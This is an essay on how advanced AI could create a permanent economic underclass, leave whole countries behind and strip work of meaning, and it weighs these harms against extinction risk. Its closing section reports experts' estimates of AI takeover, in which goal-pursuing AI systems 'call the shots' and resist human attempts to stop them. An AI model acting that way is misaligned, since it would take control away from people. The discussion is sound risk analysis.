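*Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, makes one form of this argument. Scott Alexander discusses the essay in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If everyone has access to equally good AI investment advice, every fortune grows at the same rate and no one moves ahead of anyone else. At 20% a year, $10,000 becomes about $383,000 after 20 years and $10 million becomes about $383 million, so the richer family is still 1,000 times richer. The poorer family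 may have a good standard of living, but a family that started with nothing to invest still has nothing.

Trammell and Patel also expect the gaps to widen. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past. When capital needed labour, adding more capital made each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable, which held inequality back. Full automation would remove that restraint. They do not predict when full automation will happen, and only consider what would follow if it did.

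Income would then come almost entirely from property, so it would be distributed much as property is. Economists often measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Many poorer families own part of a house, but a cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to an automated economy and will probably not share in its growth. If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same returns, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

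They doubt that returns will be equal. Many of the fastest-growing companies stay private while they grow, and only founders, early employees and large investors can buy in. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If the richer family in the 20-year example earns 25% a year and the poorer one earns 20%, the gap between them grows from 1,000 times to about 2,260 times.

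Some poor people have become rich by founding companies, which has also kept wealth moving between families. This would end once machines that somebody owns do the founding instead. A family could still lose its fortune by spending it, but its heirs could never earn it back. Families could rise only through investments that were unlikely to succeed.

Most Americans' shares would give them little protection against losing their wages, based on figures reported by Fortune (2026). The bottom 40% of earners hold $1.7 trillion in shares and earn $1.8 trillion a year from work. The top 20% hold $49.8 trillion and earn $8.3 trillion. If shares pay out 4% a year, the bottom group's holdings bring in less than 4% of what it earns from work, and the top group's about 24%. It would take an enormous stock market boom to replace the bottom group's wages.

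### The economists' objections

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that the labour share may fall a long way, but disputes that it must go to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that reaching zero would require one of two extreme conditions, either that people have no comparative advantage in any task or that capital keeps growing faster than labour for ever.

Capital can keep growing only if its return stays above what savers require, however much capital accumulates. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5% a year for putting off spending, plus enough to replace whatever wears out or becomes obsolete. Rapid progress in AI makes it easier to substitute capital for labor, but it also makes chips obsolete sooner, so investors need a higher return to cover the cost of replacing them.

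In the earlier worked example with r = 0.5, the yearly return on capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below 16%. If capital loses 5% of its value a year and savers want a 4% return after that loss, they need only 9%, so they keep adding capital and the labour share heads towards zero. If capital loses 20% a year, they need 24%, so accumulation stops at 9 units of capital, with the labour share at a third and the wage at 1.08, up from 0.6 at the start.

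Albrecht's objection seriously weakens the claim that people's economic positions will become fixed. If workers still receive a third of income, some of them can save and rise, even if fewer do than now. The objection is much weaker against the worry about inequality, because a fall in the labour share from 60% to a third would already be a huge transfer to owners. Trammell and Patel could also reply that they were describing full automation, not the transition to it. They don't claim to know how long that transition will take, which matters to everyone alive today.

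In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), Branko Milanović, an economist who studies inequality, and the historian Nils Gilman approach the question by looking at who is rich today. They use the word *homoploutia* for people who are rich from both work and property. By their count, about 3% of Americans are in the top tenth for all three of wages, income from capital and total income, compared with less than 1% of Mexicans. The US share has risen since the early 1980s, along with income inequality, while mobility between generations has fallen.

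This class is secure because each of its two incomes can make up for a loss of the other. A lawyer with a large portfolio can live on the salary through a bad year in the markets, and on the portfolio after losing the job. The essay's Italian version, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), puts the class's income from capital at about $20,500 per person in 2022, or over $80,000 for a family of four. About 60% of US households have almost no income from capital. Milanović and Gilman think AI is ending this arrangement. If it takes the well-paid jobs, a clever student from a poor family will no longer be able to earn a high salary and turn it into property.

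In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanović had been more cautious about who would win. He imagined four classes: a "surplus population" living on benefits, service workers on low or moderate pay who fear joining it, people who are rich from both work and property, and a few thousand plutocrats. He thought the third group might grow, since its members can use their salaries to buy shares in the winning companies. He also thought AI could wipe out old capital as well as old jobs, leaving some ruined capitalists among the discontented. In a small example of such a loss, Aschenbrenner's investment fund lost billions of dollars in the summer of 2026, and people on social media joked that he was back in the permanent underclass.

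People's economic positions could also become fixed long before full automation. In August 2026 the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published an Arabic translation of a Financial Times column by Adam Shaw (name transliterated from the Arabic). Shaw warns economists to be wary of grand stories with little hard evidence, calls the views of AI workers speculation, and says labour-market data so far are limited and inconclusive. But he thinks the underclass story may point to something real. In a study of patents from the early 2000s, 30 cents of each dollar of value added by a new invention went to workers and 70 cents to profits, and most of the workers' share went to people who were already well paid.

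In Shaw's account, an underclass could persist because poorer people develop fewer skills. A fall in parents' wages can harm their children's development, and people on low incomes invest less in training, especially if training no longer pays. The effect could last for generations even if no one builds a machine that can do everything. This version is less dramatic than Trammell and Patel's and much more plausible over the next 20 years. It would also be easier to reverse, because schools and training could still change people's prospects.

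### Whether politics would correct it

An automated economy could easily afford to support everyone. In the worked example with 100 units of capital, owners receive 18.4 and workers 2.76. A 10% tax on the owners' income would raise 1.84, equal to two-thirds of all wages. Whether an underclass ends up poor would depend mostly on whether governments collect that much revenue and who they give it to.

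Trammell and Patel think redistribution should in some ways become easier while democracy lasts. Governments today let people keep much of what they earn partly so that they will work hard and start companies, and this reason disappears if machines do both. Voters also tend to see inherited fortunes as less deserved than salaries. But heavy taxes may drive capital to countries that tax it less, since robot factories that need no local workforce can go almost anywhere. A small population now limits the size of a tax haven's economy, but with automation that economy might outgrow those of the countries pressuring it.

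Money also buys influence. Gioino (2026), in *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*, reports the economist Joseph Stiglitz's fear that AI will worsen both political and economic inequality. Amodei notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US output in the Gilded Age, and that Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, already exceeds that share. Such fortunes add to his earlier worry that ordinary people will lose their leverage. Leigh adds that a handful of companies owning the best models could charge the rest of the economy for access, as toll road owners do.

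City Journal makes a very different objection, that a basic income or a jobs guarantee paid for by AI would create the underclass it was meant to prevent, by discouraging work and supporting the lives that Sawhill described in 1989. It cites evidence that small cash programmes reduce work slightly and larger ones reduce it more. This is a fair worry in an economy with plenty of decent jobs, which City Journal expects. But if AI had pushed the going wage down to $1 an hour, benefits would hardly be the reason people weren't working.

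### Whole countries left behind

Even if American politics worked perfectly, it would mainly help Americans. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Leicht argues that people in San Francisco are among the best protected from the future they fear. Americans who lose their jobs can vote for a government with the power to tax, expropriate or shut down the leading AI companies. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to the same companies has no such vote, and the companies' profits add nothing to the taxes that fund benefits in the Philippines.

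India and the Philippines are particularly exposed because they export services, and Leigh warns that cheap machine expertise threatens this route to growth. Trammell and Patel argue that the loss could last. Over the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because they had plenty of labour and could make it far more productive by importing equipment and know-how. If labour stops being useful, they lose that advantage, and a country's income depends on the capital it already has. Natural resources would protect only some countries, since they account for roughly 5% of world income. AInauten's *Will the AI economy create a permanent underclass?*, summarising a Guardian article, adds that countries outside the AI supply chain could also lose the tax revenue they would need to deal with unemployment.

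Countries may find it harder to use foreign AI than to buy it. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026), finds that AI use spreads more slowly through countries where English isn't an official language. Leicht is more concerned that the United States will ration access. When Anthropic gave selected users its Mythos model in April 2026, the first list included no foreign companies or governments, and the US government intervened when Anthropic wanted to widen it. He writes that by late May, a small group of American firms had had a two-month head start with the most capable model. If each new model does more valuable work than the last, such delays could add up.

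Leicht worries most about "middle powers", countries with advanced economies but no leading AI developer, such as those of Western Europe. They may be tempted to protect their markets and build their own, weaker AI. Companies forced to use it would fall behind foreign rivals and need protection in turn, until much of the economy was shielded from foreign competition. He calls the result a periphery and not an underclass because people there would still be comfortable, and getting richer by today's standards. But they would have less and less to offer the countries at the centre, and less say in what those countries did.

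The argument depends on the newest models staying much more useful than those a few months older, and on nobody giving away something nearly as good. Leicht thinks Chinese companies are moving away from releasing their models for free, but if anyone keeps releasing strong free models, rationing by Washington would matter much less. Milanović sees a possible advantage for societies that adopt less AI. They might keep a familiar class structure, including a middle class, and be politically calmer than rich countries that had automated away their middle class.

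## The argument that people will lose meaning when work goes

An automated economy could afford to keep everyone out of poverty. Some people who accept this still expect a world without work to go badly, because a job also gives people something to aim at, standing among others, a reason to get up at a particular time, and the knowledge that someone would be worse off without them. Governments can give everyone money, but they have no obvious way to provide these other benefits.

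The ordinary form of this worry is about losing jobs. Someone who loses a job may find purpose elsewhere, like a retired accountant who keeps the books for a hospice. The deeper worry is that no human effort, paid or unpaid, will make any difference once AI does everything better. If software can keep the hospice's books for free and with fewer mistakes, the hospice is only letting the accountant help out of kindness, and she will probably realise it. This loss is different from disempowerment, because she might still have a vote and some influence over her society.

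Dario Amodei gave the usual reply in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and that this doesn't seem to bother them much. He also said he enjoys video games, swimming and talking to friends, none of which has any economic value. Romero (2026) answers in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that games and walks may not be enough for people who have built their lives around intellectual work.

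Amodei is right that people can live happily with being outclassed. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and chess is still popular. But being outclassed is different from being unnecessary. A mediocre doctor is useful today because the best doctors are busy and patients would otherwise wait longer or see nobody. If unlimited copies of a better doctor were available, patients would no longer need the mediocre one. Chess players didn't face this loss, because nobody needed them to play in the first place.

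### Keynes on leisure

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off within a century. He thought "technological unemployment" would be temporary and that the permanent problem would be how to use free time. He argued that people had evolved to struggle for a living, so solving the economic problem would deprive them of their traditional purpose, and he expected something like a general "nervous breakdown" to follow.

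Keynes's evidence was thin. He pointed to the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook and clean but had found nothing they enjoyed more, and to rich people without duties or ties, most of whom he thought had failed at leisure. He proposed sharing out the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week, while people gradually learned to value things for their own sake. He expected them to come to admire people who knew how to enjoy the day, rather than the pursuit of money.

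Incomes have risen roughly as much as Keynes predicted, but full-time workers still work far more than the fifteen hours a week he expected. Part of the explanation, as Keynes himself noted, is that some wants are for being ahead of other people, and a general rise in incomes doesn't satisfy those.

Keynes's essay also helps less than it seems to with the deeper worry about meaning. He imagined people who stop working because they have enough, and who could still do useful things if they chose. He even said it would remain reasonable to work for others' benefit once it was no longer reasonable to work for one's own. If an AI did everything better than people, they would lose that purpose too.

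### Danaher and Bostrom on life after usefulness

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that most people should welcome the end of jobs because employers have too much power over workers, work takes over the rest of life, and many people dislike what they do. He is much more worried about automation outside work. He argues that an achievement requires someone's effort to bring about something valuable, and that if machines make the discoveries and cure the diseases, human effort no longer brings about much of value.

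Danaher considers two responses. People could merge with machines to stay useful, which he calls the "cyborg utopia". He finds this tempting but doubts it, partly because it depends on technology nobody has and partly because it could preserve the competition that makes work unpleasant. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people give up trying to be useful and devote themselves to games and other pursuits whose stakes are limited to the pursuit itself. These pursuits needn't involve a computer. He borrows from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole by hand but chooses to hit it with a club.

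Games can demand skill, courage and years of practice, but people now play them alongside things that matter in other ways, and it is hard to know how they would feel about golf if there were nothing else. Suits himself raised this doubt in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He imagined a utopia where machines already know everything, so a scientist can investigate only by choosing not to look up the answer, as people do with crosswords. He ended by wondering whether people would still think their lives worth living if they learned that those lives were only games.

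In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his work on existential risk, distinguishes "shallow redundancy", where nobody needs people's paid labour, from "deep redundancy", where their unpaid efforts are pointless too. Exercising to get fit would be pointless, for example, if a pill gave the same benefit. Even bringing up a child might become hard to justify if a robot did it better.

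Bostrom replies that life could contain enormous pleasure and rich experiences, and that people could do things for their own sake. He also suggests that they could take on artificial purposes, perhaps with the help of technology that made them care about their goals. His strongest suggestion is that some purposes depend on who carries them out. If a friend wants a particular person at her wedding, or a tradition requires human beings to keep it going, a machine cannot take their place.

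The suggestion about technology is less convincing, because altering someone so that they stop minding a loss doesn't show that they have lost nothing. Bostrom also assumes a "solved world", where people have already dealt with poverty, politics and dangerous AI. This lets him isolate the question of purpose, but it leaves out the decades in which some people would still be needed and others would not.

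### What unemployment and retirement do to people

The classic study of life without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile mill closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, collecting diaries of how people spent their days and timing how fast they walked. The men had much more free time but used the free library less, and its loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. Men walked more slowly and stopped more often than women, who still had households to run.

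Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides pay: a daily structure, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, status, and regular activity. Marienthal fits this account, but its people were also desperately poor. Families that had kept up their spirits had about 34 schillings a month per adult, while the most apathetic had about 19. So Marienthal can't show how people with enough money would cope without work.

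Later researchers tried to separate the loss of a job from the loss of pay. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed West German men aged 20 to 64 from 1984 to 1989. The men rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 each year. The study compared each man with himself over time, so the result wasn't distorted by gloomy men being more likely to lose their jobs. Satisfaction fell by an average of 1.19 points among men who became unemployed and rose by 1.12 among those who found work again. The study found no sign that men got used to being unemployed.

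With household income held constant, unemployment cut a man's odds of rating his life at 8 or above by about 60%, while halving his income cut them by only about 9%. An earlier version of the paper attributed 85 to 93% of the total harm to something other than money. That probably understates the importance of money, because the income data covered only one month for each household, and a rough measure tends to make an effect look smaller than it is. Some later evidence from the same survey suggests that unemployed people who can afford what they need may lose little or no satisfaction. Even so, the error would have to be very large for income to be the main explanation.

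Men over 50 who had left the labour force were an exception. They were no less satisfied than men with jobs. In *Changing Identity* (2011), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb used the same survey, now covering 1984 to 2009, to follow 696 long-term unemployed people into retirement. Their daily lives changed very little and their incomes rose by only about 6%, but their average satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47. People who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) quotes a comparison that puts the gain at about twice what newlyweds report.

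Hetschko and colleagues favour the explanation that society expects people of working age to have a job but doesn't expect it of pensioners. When unemployed people retire, they no longer fall short of that expectation. The gain was larger among people who had no choice about retiring, which makes it less likely that it came from people choosing to retire when they already felt better. It was also larger for men than for women, as one would expect if men are under more pressure to have a job. But retirement closed only about a third of the gap between the two groups. Poorer health and lower incomes probably account for some of the rest.

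If social norms cause much of the harm, mass unemployment might hurt each person less than unemployment does now. British studies have found a smaller gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed people where unemployment is higher. IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness* reports that unemployment hurts more where work norms are strong, and that governments have little scope to change those norms. In Marienthal, however, unemployed people did badly even though hardly anyone else had a job either. They were also poor, so it's unclear how much of the harm came from joblessness itself.

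How people judge their lives can also differ from how they feel during the day. In research that Hetschko and colleagues describe, long-term unemployed people rated their lives much lower than employed people did, but over a whole day the two groups felt about the same overall. The unemployed were sadder during any given activity, but spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. A world without work could therefore be fairly pleasant from hour to hour but leave people dissatisfied with their lives as a whole.

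Giving people money without taking away their jobs is a different test. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group $50 a month. The larger payments led people to work roughly one or two hours a week less, and they spent most of the extra time on leisure. The unearned money did them no serious harm, but their stress and mental health improved only in the first year, and the improvement had faded by the second.

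None of these studies covers a world in which nobody is needed. The unemployed Germans lived among people who had jobs, and could hope to get one. The pensioners could look back on working lives, and the Americans mostly kept working and knew the payments would end. In every case there were children to raise and neighbours to help, and no machine could do these things better. The evidence is useful for understanding what happens when people lose jobs, but it reveals almost nothing about the deeper worry that people would lose meaning if nobody needed them.

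### Mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

Research mathematicians are perhaps the first group for whom the deeper worry, about the loss of meaning, has become practical. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), whose title means roughly that young mathematicians' faith in their calling is shattered, describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November. The proof has about 17 million lines of computer code, and a computer had checked every line before human mathematicians could follow the argument.

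Between these two results, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed their peers about AI in mathematics. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports 268 responses from graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, collected between 17 September and 8 October. Of the respondents, 69.9% thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The three students call the survey an informal temperature check. They recruited people through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so the most worried may have been the most likely to reply.

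Romero also reports that about 76% of respondents expected AI to make it harder to get a permanent academic job, and that 77% felt less motivated to do research, while 10% felt more motivated. If AI solved a problem they had worked on, 86 respondents said they would be very unhappy and 6 said they would be very happy.

These figures don't separate fear about careers from loss of purpose. Someone may plan to leave because they expect universities to stop hiring or because the work no longer seems worth doing. Even low motivation could come from career concerns, since there is less reason to spend two months on a problem if a rival with an AI subscription can publish the answer first.

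The written answers separate the two better. One respondent feared that a university would rather give a professor $2,000 of AI use than pay $40,000 a year for a postdoc, which is a worry about jobs. Another asked, "what value will I bring in my TT [tenure-track] role, if any?", a worry that a salary would not resolve. A third compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, which people can cross safely without ever having touched the rock of the valley below or knowing why the bridge had to be there.

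Some respondents saw no loss of purpose. One had only wanted to know the answers and didn't mind how they were found. Another thought it illogical to find mathematics beautiful but give it up because AI does it better. The loss seems to depend on what a person valued about the work. Someone who wanted to discover things nobody knew has much more to lose than someone who wanted to understand, which is still possible.

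Several senior mathematicians have suggested building the profession around understanding. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that people should stop competing with machines to produce theorems and concentrate on understanding and communicating mathematics. András Juhász of Oxford complains in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that many recent statements confuse mathematicians' fear for their jobs with the aim of mathematical research. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, says that mathematics is by definition a human practice. If so, machines can't take it over, but mathematicians won't feel needed just because the definition includes them.

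Brandenberger and colleagues asked young researchers whether they would still want a career in mathematics if their main creative task were "proof digestion", which means explaining and absorbing proofs that already exist. According to DeepTech, more than half said no. Yet the same people ranked deep understanding and beauty above solving problems as reasons for doing mathematics. Perhaps, as the bridge comparison suggests, the understanding they prize comes from finding a proof. Or perhaps they doubt that anyone would pay for digestion, as one respondent did. Because the question was about a career, the answers are consistent with either explanation.

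Mathematicians with secure jobs make a better test, because fear of losing their jobs can't explain any loss of purpose they feel. There are only anecdotes so far. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" at this stage of a career. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose job is also secure, described a loss of purpose. He wrote that he didn't expect ever again to "prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it" (quoted in Quanta Magazine, *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026).

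Mathematicians are unusual in that most of them could have earned more doing something else but chose mathematics because they loved it. Someone who answers complaints for an airline might miss the colleagues and the routine, but probably wouldn't miss being the first to solve a problem.

### Why meaning gets less attention

When asked about the future of their field, a few mathematicians said the possible extinction of humanity made the question seem small. One said it felt like being a dinosaur worried that the meteor's shadow would spoil a trip to the beach.

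People who fear losing their income are likely to put off worrying about meaning, since it becomes the main problem only if AI neither kills people nor leaves them poor. The worry can also sound like one that only comfortable people have. There is no monthly statistic for loss of meaning comparable to the unemployment rate, and nobody has proposed a law that would obviously fix it. Politicians can promise benefits or safety tests more easily than they can promise that people will feel needed.

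Some of the concern about losing meaning may be expressed as concern about losing jobs. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that American voters disliked a universal basic income but were much more open to a federal jobs guarantee, according to Sun. If voters cared only about money, they would have little reason to prefer the policy that makes them work for it. But their preference may reflect a belief that people should earn what they get, which concerns fairness rather than their own sense of purpose.

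### Clark's proposal for relational work

In one of the few concrete proposals, Jack Clark suggests employing many more people in teaching and nursing, on far better pay. These are relational jobs, in which the presence of a person is part of the service. Someone who might have gone into customer service could train as a teacher's assistant, which he expects many people would find more fulfilling. AI would generate the wealth to pay for the jobs. Sun notes that this would preserve work as a source of purpose and bargaining power, unlike a basic income.

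The German evidence gives Clark's proposal some support. If most of the harm of unemployment comes from something other than lost income, providing jobs should help more than providing benefits, as Winkelmann and Winkelmann themselves concluded. The proposal also fits Bostrom's point that some purposes depend on who carries them out. For example, a child attached to a particular assistant needs that person, however good the software is.

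There may not be enough such jobs. The United States has about 4 million schoolteachers and over 3 million registered nurses, in a labour force of around 170 million. Doubling both would employ only about another 4% of the labour force. Many people who look after children or the sick also find the work exhausting. Higher pay and smaller classes would help, but some people would still be unsuited to it.

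It is also unclear who would pay. Clark told Sun that Anthropic and other companies would have to "deliver on the money side". But when she asked whether his institute would lobby for redistribution, he said policy advocacy came at the end of a very long chain of work. Without taxes or some other claim on the companies' profits, schools and hospitals could not hire all these people.

The hardest objection is that the jobs might become a pretence. If pupils came to learn more from software and to prefer it, governments could keep paying classroom assistants to sit with them. The assistants would still have colleagues and a routine, but they would be in the same position as the accountant at the hospice.

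## The case for putting extinction first

Someone who has lost a job, an income or a sense of purpose is still alive and can look for another. People who put extinction first think this is the most important difference between these losses and extinction. Most of them expect AI to put people out of work, and many think job loss is more likely than extinction. They argue that extinction deserves priority anyway because it would be far worse and irreversible. They also doubt that job loss will happen first.

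### Who holds this view and what they estimate

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade is a personal view. He thinks current risks are low, as Maxwell reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026), but he worries about systems that companies have yet to build.

Paul Christiano thinks the danger is closer. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, though he speaks about the risk as a private citizen. On 9 November he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano meant AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and a person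 who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%. In the same interview, he gave a chance of about one in three that superintelligence would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, his view changed partly because he saw OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produce hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

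Other estimates vary widely. Axios collected figures from Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. By far the lowest figure comes from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament whose participants included people with a strong record of predicting nearer-term events.

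| Who | What might happen | When | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, with development at full speed | Within three years | About 50% |
| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | No date | 10–20% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
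| AI researchers (median) | Existential catastrophe | Depends on the question | 5% or 10% |
| Proven forecasters (median) | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |

Averaging these numbers would make no sense, because they cover different events over different periods. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover or soon after, but he also considers the possibility that people survive but lose control of their future. The forecasters gave their answers before ChatGPT came out, and some might answer differently now.

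### Comparing the expected losses

The simplest argument for putting extinction first is that its expected loss is larger. The essay on unemployment and AI safety compared only deaths, which leaves out most of the harm of losing a job. Counting years of good life is fairer.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 60% chance of putting a fifth of the world's workers out of work. There are about 8 billion people, so the first risk amounts to 400 million expected deaths. There are about 3.6 billion workers, so the second amounts to 432 million expected job losses. The two numbers are nearly equal, so which risk is more serious depends on how much worse it is to die than to lose a job.

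If the average person has 40 years left to live, the expected loss from extinction is 400 million × 40, or 16 billion years. If unemployment lasts ten years and makes each year a quarter less good, every worker who loses a job loses the equivalent of 2.5 years. The total is about 1.1 billion years, so the expected loss from extinction is about 15 times as large. The German evidence suggests that a quarter is too high, since unemployment there took a little over one point off a ten-point scale.

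The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. The last column gives the chance of extinction at which the two losses would be equal.

| Assumptions | Loss from unemployment (years) | Loss from extinction (years) | Break-even chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 1.1 billion | 16 billion | 0.3% |
| As above, but a 0.1% chance of extinction | 1.1 billion | 0.3 billion | 0.3% |
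| As above, but unemployment lasts 40 years | 4.3 billion | 16 billion | 1.4% |
| Unemployment lasts 40 years and halves the value of each | 8.6 billion | 16 billion | 2.7% |
| The same, and two relatives of each worker suffer equally | 25.9 billion | 16 billion | 8.1% |
| As in the first row, plus one future generation of 8 billion people who would live 80 years each | 1.1 billion | 48 billion | 0.1% |

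Raising the chance of unemployment from 60% to 100% makes little difference, since it increases the expected loss by only two-thirds. The chance of extinction matters much more, and so does how long and how badly unemployment hurts people. The fifth row is close to a permanent underclass, in which workers and their families lose half the value of the rest of their lives. That is a larger expected loss than a 5% chance of extinction, but extinction is again the larger loss at Hubinger's 10%.

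The size of the expected loss also isn't enough to decide where the next dollar should go, which is the purpose of the test of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose a sum of money could remove either a thousandth of the loss from extinction or a fiftieth of the loss from unemployment. Using the figures in the first row, the money would save 16 million years if spent on preventing extinction and about 22 million if spent on unemployment.

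### How much prevention would be worth

Jones asks how much a country should pay to reduce the risk from AI, leaving unemployment aside and counting only people who are already alive. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head (about $85,000). During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

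What a country should actually spend depends on whether spending works. Jones derives this rule:

s ÷ (1 − s) = e × d × v

Here s is the share of national income to spend on prevention, d is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The variable e is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for e, 1% for d and 180 for v, s is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of national income.

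Jones's full model gives a much higher figure. He assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending could cut it by at most half, and that spending a whole year's income would cut it by a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for a decade. Counting one future generation raises this to 29.5%. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in about a third of them, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

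Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, so e is a guess, and the results depend heavily on such guesses. Jones's work shows that a large budget would be justified if safety spending is even moderately effective, but it can't show that the spending is that effective.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate whether such AI should be built at all. They find that even if it raised economic growth to 30% a year, a planner acting for everyone's benefit should go ahead only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. Hubinger's figure is more than 35 times as high. But Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer, so the acceptable risk depends on what people would gain.

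### What people can recover from

In 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. It took a world war to bring that down to about one in a hundred by 1944. Societies have recovered from depressions, famines and plagues because there were survivors to rebuild them, but extinction would leave none.

Extinction would be permanent, which affects when people need to act as well as how bad the outcome would be. A government unsure whether AI will cause mass unemployment can design a benefit now and start paying it only if jobs disappear. If the benefit is too small or discourages work, a later government can change it. Some people will suffer in the meantime, but waiting also shows what works. A government can't wait in the same way to see whether AI will kill everyone, because if it did, no one would be left to correct the mistake.

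Christiano makes the same argument about losing control. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He told Patel that AI developers' methods of assessing risk are probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong.

The contrast is clearest with ordinary unemployment and much weaker with a permanent underclass, which by definition lasts, and which voters might be unable to end if the wealthy had bought enough political influence. Unemployment also causes some permanent losses, since a worker who spends ten years without a job doesn't get those years back when the economy recovers.

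### Whether job loss would come first

Many people who accept all this still want to deal with jobs first, because they expect job loss to come sooner. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, disputes that order in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*.

He first asks what it would take to put people out of work permanently. If AI drove every truck in the United States, more than 3 million drivers would lose their jobs, but he expects they would find others, as displaced workers have for centuries. To keep them unemployed, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task anyone pays for. That includes looking after people who want human company, doing fiddly manual work and interviewing their neighbours. If automation had made everyone else richer, such jobs might even pay well.

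So lasting mass unemployment requires AI and robots that can do everything that, say, the least skilled tenth of workers can do. Karnofsky suspects that such AI would not have to advance much further to do everything that successful scientists and engineers do. The gap looks wide to people because science is harder for them than cleaning a hotel room, but it may not be harder for a machine.

AI might be able to do scientists' work before it can do most other jobs. It could greatly speed up research, including research on AI and weapons, while still being unable to comfort a patient or fix a pipe. Humanity could then be in danger while most people still had jobs.

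Events in 2026 fit the first half of Karnofsky's argument. AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet US unemployment was still low in June. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel similarly expects superintelligence by 2030 but says it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. The second half of the argument remains untested, because proving theorems doesn't show that AI can overpower people.

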